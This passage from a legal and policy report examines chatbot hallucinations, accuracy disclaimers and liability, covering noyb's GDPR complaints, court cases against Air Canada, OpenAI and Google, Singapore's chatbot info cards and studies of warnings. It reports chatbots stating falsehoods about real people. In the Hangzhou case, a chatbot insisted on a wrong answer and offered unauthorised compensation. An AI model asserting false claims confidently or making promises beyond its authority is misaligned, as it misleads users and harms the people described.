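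Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a standard reply. In March 2025, noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model to produce accurate results about Holmen. noyb also asked for temporary limits on the use of his data and suggested a fine. By then, ChatGPT had begun searching the web when users asked about a person, and it no longer repeated the story.

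Neither complaint has led to a decision. The Austrian authority first tried to get the two sides to settle. In September 2024 it concluded that the case was not for Austria alone to handle, and a complaints unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission had the file by January 2025, according to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Noyb's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the case as pending in autumn 2026.

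In the Norwegian case, noyb tried to prevent the Irish commission from taking the lead by directing the complaint at OpenAI's American company and arguing that the Dublin office mostly employed sales staff and had no real power over the model. The commission became the lead authority anyway. The last entry in noyb's online case log dates from 30 June 2025, and the case was still pending in November 2026.

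### Whether a disclaimer can satisfy a duty of accuracy

OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli replies that admitting to a breach "does not make the law go away". In its complaint, noyb uses OpenAI's warnings as evidence against the company, arguing that a company that says its output may not accurately reflect real people has in effect admitted that it cannot comply. A notice like those AGCM accepted under consumer law could therefore count against a provider under data protection law.

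This reading goes too far. The GDPR requires reasonable steps, so admitting that some errors will remain is not admitting a breach. But noyb is right that a notice does little for the person whose data is wrong, who is the person article 5(1)(d) protects. A warning under the chat box is addressed to the reader. It might have made a neighbour of Holmen's doubt the story, but the story would still have been false.

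A taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, has come closest to giving an official answer. In May 2024 the taskforce found that OpenAI's transparency measures helped people avoid misinterpreting ChatGPT's output but were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024). These were only "preliminary views", according to William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, and the investigations behind them ended in February 2024.

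*AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* (Christakis, 2024) makes the best case for giving notices more weight. Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, calls the notices "explainers" rather than disclaimers because they help people understand how a chatbot works. The GDPR's accuracy principle developed around databases, where a company can find and correct a wrong entry, but a language model has no such entry for Schrems's birthday.

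Data protection authorities disagree about whether a language model contains personal data. Hamburg's authority argued in July 2024 that it does not, so people can demand corrections to a chatbot's output but not to the model itself. Critics reply that a model must contain personal data if it can output it. The French authority and a joint body of the German authorities favour deciding case by case, and the European Data Protection Board took a similar position in December 2024.

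The dispute matters for Holmen because noyb argues that false data may remain inside the model even though ChatGPT has stopped repeating it. OpenAI has to correct only ChatGPT's output if Hamburg is right, but it may have to change the model if noyb is right. The group suggests that nobody could be sure of erasing the falsehood without completely retraining the model.

In provisional guidance from April 2024, Britain's data protection authority, the ICO, proposed instead that the required accuracy should depend on what a system is for. Under this proposal, a tool that helps game designers invent plots can produce false statements about real people, but one that summarizes customer complaints has to get them right. The ICO applies British law, but the EU article also refers to the purposes of the processing, a phrase that noyb omits when it describes the duty in its Norwegian complaint.

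This argument is stronger for a fiction tool than for ChatGPT. When someone asks a general chatbot who a person is, the purpose is factual. A notice might change what the user expects, but it can hardly change that purpose.

Christakis describes three measures to supplement notices: filters that recognize private individuals' names, lists of people who have asked for removal, and checks against outside sources. His main concern is that strict rules, such as fines for a wrong celebrity birthday that harms nobody, would make chatbots less useful in Europe. This is a reasonable objection to fining OpenAI over Schrems's birthday, but a weak one in Holmen's case.

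An authority applying the words "every reasonable step" could ask what a provider did to stop its model guessing about people, which would be a better test than the wording of a notice. Developers can largely control how readily a model guesses. OpenAI presented Schrems with a choice between a wrong date and no information about him, but a model can also leave out a date it has no grounds for. Adding web search apparently ended the false story about Holmen, so useful steps exist, though this does not prove that OpenAI could reasonably have taken that one sooner.

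### A legal duty to tell the truth

The AI Act and the GDPR would have done little for the woman who asked about ibuprofen. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute examine European human rights law, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and product liability law, and find only limited, sector-specific duties to tell the truth. They propose a broader duty on providers of both specialized and general-purpose models.

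Wachter and colleagues base their argument on a harm they call *careless speech*, which occurs when a model produces plausible, helpful and confident text that contains factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Each flaw may be too small for anyone to complain about. An answer might leave out an exception to a rule, or present one side of a scholarly dispute as settled. They fear that such flaws will accumulate and gradually damage science, education and the facts that democratic societies share. They also expect knowledge to become more uniform, because many people will get similar answers from a few models.

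Careless speech, unlike disinformation, requires no intent to deceive. Its harm also differs from the harm to Holmen, who could identify himself as the victim and file a complaint. Ordinary legal claims work badly when the damage consists of millions of slight distortions spread across a society, so Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell want a duty that applies before anyone can prove a loss.

They look for models in the duties of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and in a German case about Google's autocomplete function. Google had suggested defamatory words next to a businessman's name, and in 2013 Germany's highest civil court held that the company could be liable if it failed to act after learning of the violation. The case shows that a court can hold a company responsible for words its software put together. But it concerned one man's reputation and a duty to respond to a complaint,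 which is much narrower than a general duty to tell the truth.

One objection to a truth duty is that somebody has to decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues want providers to align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes. This could work for choosing which sources a model should favour or how it should present a disputed question, but a vote cannot settle whether two drugs interact. Governments of any persuasion might also abuse a truth duty. The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy" shows how easily a rule about accuracy can take on a political slant.

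Another difficulty is that people use chatbots for many different purposes. Christakis warns that strict accuracy rules could hamper brainstorming, creative writing and translation, where the risk is low. A legal duty to tell the truth could exempt such uses, but the exemption could be hard to apply because a single conversation may move from a short story to a tax question.

The predicted harm is also hard to measure. Researchers can count invented citations in court filings, but to show that chatbots had degraded a society's knowledge, they would have to separate the effect of chatbots from the effects of social media, schooling and the decline of newspapers. This makes it hard to say how strict a duty the harm would justify, but it does not make the concern unreasonable, since waiting for proof of slow damage could mean acting too late.

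Some of these problems would be smaller if the duty concerned confidence instead of truth. A regulator could require that nearly all the answers a model presents as certain be right, and that the model abstain or express doubt when it is likely to be wrong. Testing this would still require known correct answers, so the rule would work for drug interactions and dates but not for contested history. It would also miss the subtle omissions that worry Wachter and colleagues most.

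### Singapore's information card

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued its *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* on 20 July 2026, the same day the Commission published its guidelines on article 50. The authority describes them as among the first of their kind in the world, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2026). They are for "deployers", meaning whoever makes a chatbot available to the public. OpenAI is therefore a deployer of ChatGPT in Singapore, whereas the EU would call it the provider. Singapore's guidelines do not cover chatbots that a company uses only internally.

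The central proposal is a *chatbot info card*, which IMDA compares to a medical label. The card can be a document, web page or pop-up, and it brings together information that companies now scatter across terms of service, privacy policies and blog posts. IMDA chose its four areas after interviewing local users about what they wanted to know.

| Area of the card | Examples of what it can cover | What "AI can make mistakes. Check the answers." covers |
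|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot can be used for | Suitable tasks, limitations, age limits, prohibited uses | Only that it has limitations |
| How reliable and safe it is | Risks, safeguards, how well they work, precautions | That errors occur and users should check |
| How it uses and protects data | What it collects, who has access, whether the data trains models | Nothing |
| How to report issues | Contact details, what users can report, what happens next | Nothing |

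The guidelines include a sample card for TalkPAL, a fictional general-purpose chatbot. The card starts with an overview, then explains what TalkPAL does and which uses are prohibited, and ends with data practices and ways to give feedback. The part on safety and reliability has separate pages on harmful responses, younger users, high-risk queries and healthy usage, but the card has no separate page on ordinary factual errors.

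A detailed card could help the woman with the question about ibuprofen. For health, law and finance, IMDA suggests explaining whether the chatbot treats risky questions differently, how the company knows this works, and when to consult a professional. For example, a card might state that the chatbot refers people with questions about drug interactions to a pharmacist, but that it missed one such question in ten during testing. She would then know that a combination is not necessarily safe just because the chatbot didn't refer her, which she couldn't learn from a one-line notice.

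But a company can meet the guidelines' minimum and tell her much less. The minimum is one "substantive disclosure" in each area, a safety statement with a link to the card when someone first uses the chatbot, and easy access to the card afterwards. "We take safety seriously" does not count as substantive. IMDA's example of one that does is a statement that the chatbot can produce factual errors and that users should verify its answers before relying on them for important decisions. DeepSeek's Italian notice already says nearly the same, so a minimal card would add information about data and complaints but hardly anything about accuracy.

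The guidelines are also meant to let users compare chatbots, which general notices cannot do, but they probably won't let users compare accuracy. Companies can describe how well their safeguards work in words instead of publishing scores, so one company's card might say "extensive testing" and another's "regular expert review". A bank that builds its chatbot on another company's model has to disclose only what is reasonably available to it, and does not have to vouch for the developer's internal tests. This is fair to the bank, but its customers may not get the most useful figure.

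Because a card can also go out of date, IMDA recommends showing when the company last revised it and which version of the chatbot it describes. The company should update the card when a change of model significantly alters the chatbot's reasoning, but may not need to for a minor upgrade. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more readily than GPT-6 Astra, and a company could easily treat such a release as minor even though it affects how far users should trust the answers.

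Companies including Google, Meta, Singapore Airlines and the banks DBS and OCBC plan to introduce cards within 12 months, according to The Straits Times' *New transparency guidelines for genAI chatbots*. Their cards will show whether companies do more than the minimum when they can't be fined for doing only that.

In September 2026 MP Cassandra Lee asked whether the government was considering mandatory disclosures for sensitive uses such as healthcare. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), did not commit itself. It called the guidelines a voluntary baseline and said that, when addressing specific risks, the government would consider how companies deploy the technology, what harm could result and how well existing measures work.

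## Who is liable when someone relies on a confident wrong answer?

Regulators who pursue deceptive marketing rarely compensate a person who lost money because of one false answer, so that person usually has to sue. A user who acted on the answer generally has to show that relying on it was reasonable. Someone the answer was about, like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, did not rely on it and would normally sue for defamation, where the court asks what readers would have understood the words to mean. A warning under the chat box can matter in both kinds of case, even though only the user has seen it.

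### An airline's chatbot gets the refund rule wrong

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied in time, and learned that the airline did not reduce fares after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

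Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia's online small-claims tribunal, which treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

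Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed out that the right answer was on another page. Rivers replied that it had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He found Moffatt's reliance reasonable and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. (Two addition errors of C$10 each, both in the airline's favour, seem to have crept into the calculation. The tribunal's own figures for fares and taxes give C$670.88.)

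The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked and relied on contract terms it did not produce. The chatbot may not have used a large language model, since the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's release, but Rivers' reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. He held the airline responsible for everything on its site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The decision mentions no accuracy notice, so it does not show how much one would have helped the airline.

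### A journalist who did not believe ChatGPT

Warnings helped OpenAI in a case brought by Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Walters, who was not a party to it, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found within about 90 minutes that the story was false and never published it, according to the ABA Journal.

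Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. The court first refused to dismiss the case, without giving reasons, but Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, before any trial. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes three independent grounds for the ruling: the output had no defamatory meaning, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters could not recover damages.

The first ground depends on warnings. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) argued that nobody could have read the output that way. Cason agreed that a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" would not have believed the output without checking.

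Riehl, however, had unusually strong reasons to doubt the answer. He had seen repeated warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link he gave it, and its training data ended before the lawsuit began. Someone without that background who asked who Mark Walters was, and got a fluent paragraph about embezzlement with a disclaimer in small type below it, would have had much less reason for doubt. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a notice by itself prevents a false answer from being defamatory. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a law professor's post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that if such disclaimers were always enough, there would be no point in bringing these suits.

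Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would hallucinate. Cason rejected this because it would make a developer liable for every mistaken output "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove *actual malice*, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made industry-leading efforts to reduce errors and warn users, and Walters did not challenge this.

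Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damages. Each ground was enough to defeat the claim, so OpenAI would have won even if ChatGPT had displayed no warning.

### German courts disagree about AI Overviews

In January 2026, when users typed the name of the online shop Verlagshaus24 into Google, it suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"). Those who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices, subscription traps and frequent name changes. Google's system had confused the Munich publishing group behind the shop with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the group.

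The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google on 2 February and then applied for an injunction. On 28 May, a regional court in Munich granted most of what they asked for (LG München I, 2026). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

German law distinguishes between directly causing an infringement and contributing to someone else's. A direct infringer must stop even if it was not at fault. A search engine that lists other people's pages normally counts as a contributor and must act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Google argued that its overviews deserved the same treatment because they summarize other people's content.

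The court disagreed, mainly because Google's system had written the answer in its own words and structure, including a section of advice for readers, and had made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court therefore treated the overview as Google's own statement, since only Google controls the AI and its algorithms. It added that victims would otherwise have a gap in their protection, because they could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusation.

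Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court accepted that this might be true, but said that a speaker normally remains liable for a false statement even if further research could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. Like a headline, the overview was complete in itself, and it gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

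Google had labelled the text as an AI overview and let users open a menu with more information about it. The court evidently regarded neither the label nor the menu as a warning about accuracy. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" beside the answer would have weakened one of the court's arguments, but the false claim would still have been Google's own.

The ruling orders Google to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but it does not award the publishers damages. Richard Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW in June 2026 that the ruling was not final and that Google would appeal.

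On 1 June, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view. It rejected a perfume company's trademark and competition law claims over AI answers that named its brands alongside cheaper imitations. According to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*, the court held that the search engine had no "decisive influence" on what the answers said and that an average user would recognize them as a compilation of other sites.

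The two courts' results are easier to reconcile than their reasoning, because the Berlin answers apparently summarized real pages fairly accurately, while the Munich overview contained an invented connection. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, German decisions on both sides follow the same principle that a provider loses a search engine's special protection if users understand the output as the provider's own statement. But the two courts make different assumptions about users. The Munich court's assumptions fit the survey evidence better, since most people do not consistently click through to the sources. The Berlin court's claim about Google's influence is also weak, because Google chooses the model and decides how the answers look.

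### A chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

On 29 June 2025, a user in China asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot still said it was right and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. After the user pasted in the university's own admissions information, the chatbot said it had made an error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan, according to the legal newspaper Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026).

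The court dismissed the claim. It reasoned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise for itself or as the company's agent. It also held that a chatbot's output is a service and not a product, as Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports. The user therefore had to prove fault. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains that the company had met its duty of care by using technical measures common in the industry to improve accuracy and reminding users that answers might be wrong. The user had also shown no actual harm.

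CTILS dates the ruling to December 2025, while Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates it to January 2026. Neither side appealed, so the ruling is final.

This outcome is consistent with the Air Canada decision, even though only Air Canada had to pay for what its chatbot said. The tribunal compensated Moffatt for a loss that came from believing a false statement about the airline's own fares, rather than enforcing a promise. The user in Hangzhou never believed the chatbot about the campus and lost nothing by asking. A case would be harder to decide if a student missed a deadline because of such an answer. The student could show harm, but would still have to prove that the company had been careless.

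### American suits that remain undecided

The American case closest to the Munich one concerns Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the state had never sued it. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that Wolf River sued Google on 11 March 2025 and that there were at least six AI defamation suits in the United States over two years.

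The court appears not to have ruled on the merits. If the company can prove its account, then unlike Walters it will have shown that readers believed the false claim and that it lost business as a result. The company may also have to prove only negligence if the court does not treat it as a public figure.

Another suit against Google, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), has progressed further. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's chatbots falsely accused him of sexual assault, stalking, shooting a man and other crimes. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. At this stage she had to accept his allegations as true, and Delaware requires only that success be reasonably conceivable. Google had assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. It mentioned that a disclaimer covers its AI tools, but Starbuck's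 complaint did not discuss one, and the judge did not decide how much weight to give it.

Starbuck says he alerted Google publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and that its legal department received two letters in the summer of 2025. All 22 statements he is suing over came after those letters. The timing could matter a great deal, because it is easier to show that a company disregarded the truth if someone had told it about the problem. According to a commentary from the think tank AEI, there was no evidence in *Walters* that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false.

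Other parts of Starbuck's complaint are much weaker. He relies on Google's own chatbot to allege that the false claims reached 2,843,917 users and that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its system. Google replied that one can hardly rely on the chatbot for the user count while complaining that it constantly makes things up. Such an exact figure sounds grounded but may not be. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Adams nevertheless would not rule out, before any evidence, that the system could examine its own programming. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a similar falsehood but dropped that case.

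### What the decisions have in common

| Case | The answer was about | Was the user warned? | Who sued | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | The company's own fares | No notice mentioned | The user | Airline pays |
| *Walters* | Someone else | Yes, repeatedly | The person described | OpenAI wins |
| Munich | Someone else | Only that AI wrote it | The companies described | Injunction, with an appeal announced |
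| Hangzhou | A university | Yes | The user | Provider wins |
| *Starbuck* | Someone else | Google says so | The person described | Undecided |

In the four decided cases, the companies that warned users won and the others lost, but the outcomes also match whether the complainant had been harmed. Neither Walters nor the user in Hangzhou had suffered a loss, while Moffatt had paid too much and the publishers faced continuing accusations of fraud. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the harm. They also come from four legal systems, and the Munich court needed no proof of fault because it was only ordering Google to stop.

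Judging by the courts' reasons, the strongest claims are likely to be those against a company whose chatbot misstates its own prices, rules or products, because the company knows the correct information and put the chatbot there for customers to ask. If Air Canada had displayed "This assistant can make mistakes" under its chat box, it could have argued that Moffatt should have followed the link. But it would still have had to answer Rivers' question about why a customer should trust one part of a company's website less than another, particularly when the chatbot's answer was specific and gave a deadline.

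The provider of a general chatbot has a better defence when the chatbot answers questions about another organisation, such as a university. The provider has made no particular promise about the university, and users can check the answer with the university itself. The defence is weaker if the provider has advertised the chatbot as an expert on the subject.

A warning to users is least convincing as a defence when the wrong answer harms someone else. Suppose 1,000 potential customers read a false statement that a solar company has settled a fraud case, and a notice persuades 900 of them to check or ignore it. The other 100 go to a competitor. The company loses those sales even though it had no chance to read the notice or decide whether to take the risk. Under *Walters*, the test is what a reasonable reader would believe, so the company's lawsuit could fail because 900 readers checked or ignored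 the statement. The Munich court's comparison with newspaper headlines gives more weight to the 100 who read quickly and did not check.

*Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (Cai, October 2026) describes courts as increasingly holding AI providers responsible for managing hallucination risks. That description is fair if it means that providers have to show what they did about those risks. OpenAI and the Hangzhou provider both did so and won their cases.

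### What terms of service can exclude

Providers' terms usually go further than the on-screen notice by offering the service "as is", making users responsible for checking its output, and limiting what the company will pay if something goes wrong. OpenAI's terms for American users, for example, have capped its liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user paid in the previous year. Some terms also require disputes to go to private arbitration. In 2024 a federal court in Maryland sent Jeffery Battle's defamation suit against Microsoft to arbitration. Bing had confused him with a convicted terrorist of almost the same name.

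A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, so a company cannot use its terms to limit its liability to someone who is only mentioned in a user's answer, such as a solar contractor. In *Walters*, OpenAI used its terms less directly, citing them to argue that ChatGPT is a tool that assists users and that giving Riehl an answer was therefore not publishing it. Judge Cason decided the case on other grounds.

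Consumer law limits how far a company's terms can exclude liability, even to its own users. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties. The directive lists exclusions of liability for death or injury among the terms that may be unfair. Germany prohibits standard terms that exclude liability for negligent injury or for gross negligence, and British law does not let a business exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence. American courts enforce such exclusions more readily, although many states make an exception for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

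These limits protect a user who is physically hurt better than one who loses money. An American court could well uphold a cap on liability for a wrong tax answer, and in Europe the user would have to argue that the cap is unfair.

### The EU's new product liability rules

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law. It replaces rules from 1985 and will apply to products that companies place on the market after the 2026 deadline. People harmed by a product must show that it was defective, that they suffered a kind of damage the directive covers, and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

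The directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. This is the opposite of the classification in the Hangzhou case. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts consider how the manufacturer presents the product and what instructions it gives, but according to the directive's recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability in their terms of service.

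The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. The woman in Lyon whose chatbot wrongly told her that ibuprofen was safe with her tablets could claim if she became ill. The directive does not cover purely financial loss or damage to a reputation, and companies cannot claim under it. It would therefore not have helped Moffatt, who lost money, or the Munich publishers, and it would not help someone who bought the wrong insurance policy because of a chatbot.

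Even the woman in Lyon would face the difficult question of whether a wrong answer counts as software, which the directive's recitals treat as a product, or as information, which they do not. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended applying grated horseradish to aching joints for two to five hours. The author had meant two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was separate from the printed paper.

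A chatbot provider could argue that a wrong answer about ibuprofen is also just bad advice. The woman could reply that a column is printed the same way whatever it says, whereas the chatbot's software is made to answer questions and produced the advice itself. Her argument seems stronger, but courts have not yet decided the question.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue under national fault-based rules. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with purely financial losses must therefore rely on each country's contract and negligence law. German negligence law usually does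 not compensate such losses, so a claim there will depend largely on whether the user has a contract with the company.

### The dispute over incentives

Supporters of stronger liability point out that a notice costs a provider almost nothing and shifts the cost of errors to other people. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) summarizes an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who argue that the law should treat an AI system as an agent of whoever deploys it. They reason that a company would be liable for mistakes in summaries written by people it hired, so it should not escape liability by using a machine. *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) also calls for American courts to hold the companies accountable.

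Opponents of liability fear losing useful services. Cason warned that under Walters' theory, no one could operate a large language model without facing liability for any mistake. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an article by a German law firm, predicts that providers who are liable for every generated statement will restrict their systems too much. A chatbot might then refuse to discuss any named company, including those that run scams. AEI adds that the *Walters* ruling gives journalists a reason not to rely on AI output, because doing so would be careless.

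Both sides can be right about the same service. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a year. Each is worth $1 to its user, but the provider earns 5 cents per answer, or $50,000 in all. A thousand wrong answers cause $100 of harm each, or $100,000 in all. The provider could prevent 600 of those harms by spending $20,000 to make the chatbot abstain more often.

| Rule | Profit without the improvement | Profit with it | What the provider does | Harm that victims bear |
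|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $50,000 | $30,000 | Skips the improvement | $100,000 |
| Liability for every harmful error | −$50,000 | −$10,000 | Closes the service | None |
| Liability only if it skips the improvement | −$50,000 | $30,000 | Makes the improvement | $40,000 |

Without liability, the provider saves $20,000 and victims lose an extra $60,000. Liability for every error prevents $100,000 of harm, but users lose a service worth $1 million. The third rule does best here, but this result assumes that the provider cannot charge more. If it could earn 7 cents per answer, it would make the improvement, compensate all the remaining victims and still have $10,000 left. Warnings that liability will remove useful services are therefore most credible for free or very cheap services, and they need evidence. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible,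 but the court noted that Google had not substantiated the claim.

The third rule is roughly the one that Cason and the Hangzhou court applied. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which improvements a careful provider would make. The Hangzhou court looked at measures common in the industry, and Cason accepted evidence that OpenAI's efforts led it. As the post on Eric Goldman's blog points out, a company as large as OpenAI practically sets the industry standard. If all the large providers released models that guessed too readily, each could defend itself by showing that the others did the same.

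Claimants could try to answer this with better evidence than Walters offered. Artificial Analysis found that comparable models differ widely in how often they guess, which could support an argument that a safer design was available. A court would have to weigh that against any right answers lost by abstaining more often.

The third rule also leaves $40,000 of harm with the victims. This is easier to justify for users, who benefit from the other answers and can decide when to check, than for third parties, who get nothing in return. The Munich court considered a compromise that would require a provider to check a statement only after someone complains about it. This would cost far less than checking every answer in advance. The court saw no reason to limit the duty to obvious violations, since Google could compare the overview with its sources.

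Such a duty would have to cover more than the exact text in the complaint. A newspaper can usually solve the problem by correcting its website, but a language model may repeat the accusation in different words the next day. The publishers say that another search eight days after their first complaint still returned an overview with similar main points.

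## Do general warnings change how people use AI answers?

Italy's AGCM closed its cases in return for notices telling users that answers may be wrong, and similar warnings helped OpenAI and the Hangzhou provider in court. But a notice protects users only if it changes what they do with an answer. Experiments so far suggest that notices change this little, though most were short online studies with simplified tasks.

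### What a successful notice would do

A successful warning would make people check or reject more of the wrong answers while they kept using the right ones. That differs from lowering their trust in every answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on looking things up with a chatbot, people who trusted chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. With invented numbers, two notices might work like this:

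| | Right answers used | Wrong answers used | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 76 of 80 (95%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 1.06 |
| Notice that lowers trust in everything | 60 of 80 (75%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 1.07 |
| Notice that makes users more selective | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2.25 |

Both notices would look like improvements in a study that counted only wrong answers. But the notice that lowers trust in everything prevents four mistakes and makes users lose 16 good answers, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good. With the selective notice, users avoid ten mistakes and lose four good answers.

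*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) uses the ratio in the last column to measure *appropriate reliance*. A ratio of 1 means people follow right and wrong advice equally often, so they are not telling the two apart.

### Two experiments with encouraging results

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) report the best result for general warnings in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They had GPT-3.5 answer 54 general-knowledge questions correctly, then produce one subtly false and one blatantly false version of each answer. For example, "white" became a "pale violet hue" in the subtle version and "a brilliant shade of neon green" in the blatant one. Each of 419 Americans rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half saw this warning with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

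| Answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Recognized as inaccurate, no warning | Recognized as inaccurate, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | n/a | n/a |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Blatantly false | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warning made people more doubtful of the false answers without changing their view of the genuine ones, as a good notice should. But the effect was small, and even with the warning people missed about two-thirds of the subtle falsehoods. The warning also did not stop them from liking or sharing false answers. The conditions were favourable, because two-thirds of the answers were false and the participants' main task was to rate accuracy. In ordinary use, someone asking a chatbot about a train ticket is thinking about the journey rather than the accuracy of the answer.

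Bo and colleagues came closer to measuring what people do with advice. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer they saw advice from GPT-4o, sometimes deliberately wrong, and could change their minds. One group got plain advice. Another got the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it. A third saw the words the model was unsure of highlighted, and a fourth got reasoning that implied an answer without stating it. For the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, the results were:

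| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Surprisingly, the disclaimer, the simplest of the three aids, was the only one that improved the ratio by a statistically significant margin. This result is fragile, since the p-value was 0.04 and the study made many comparisons. The other two aids made people reject more wrong advice, but they also seemed to make people reject more right advice.

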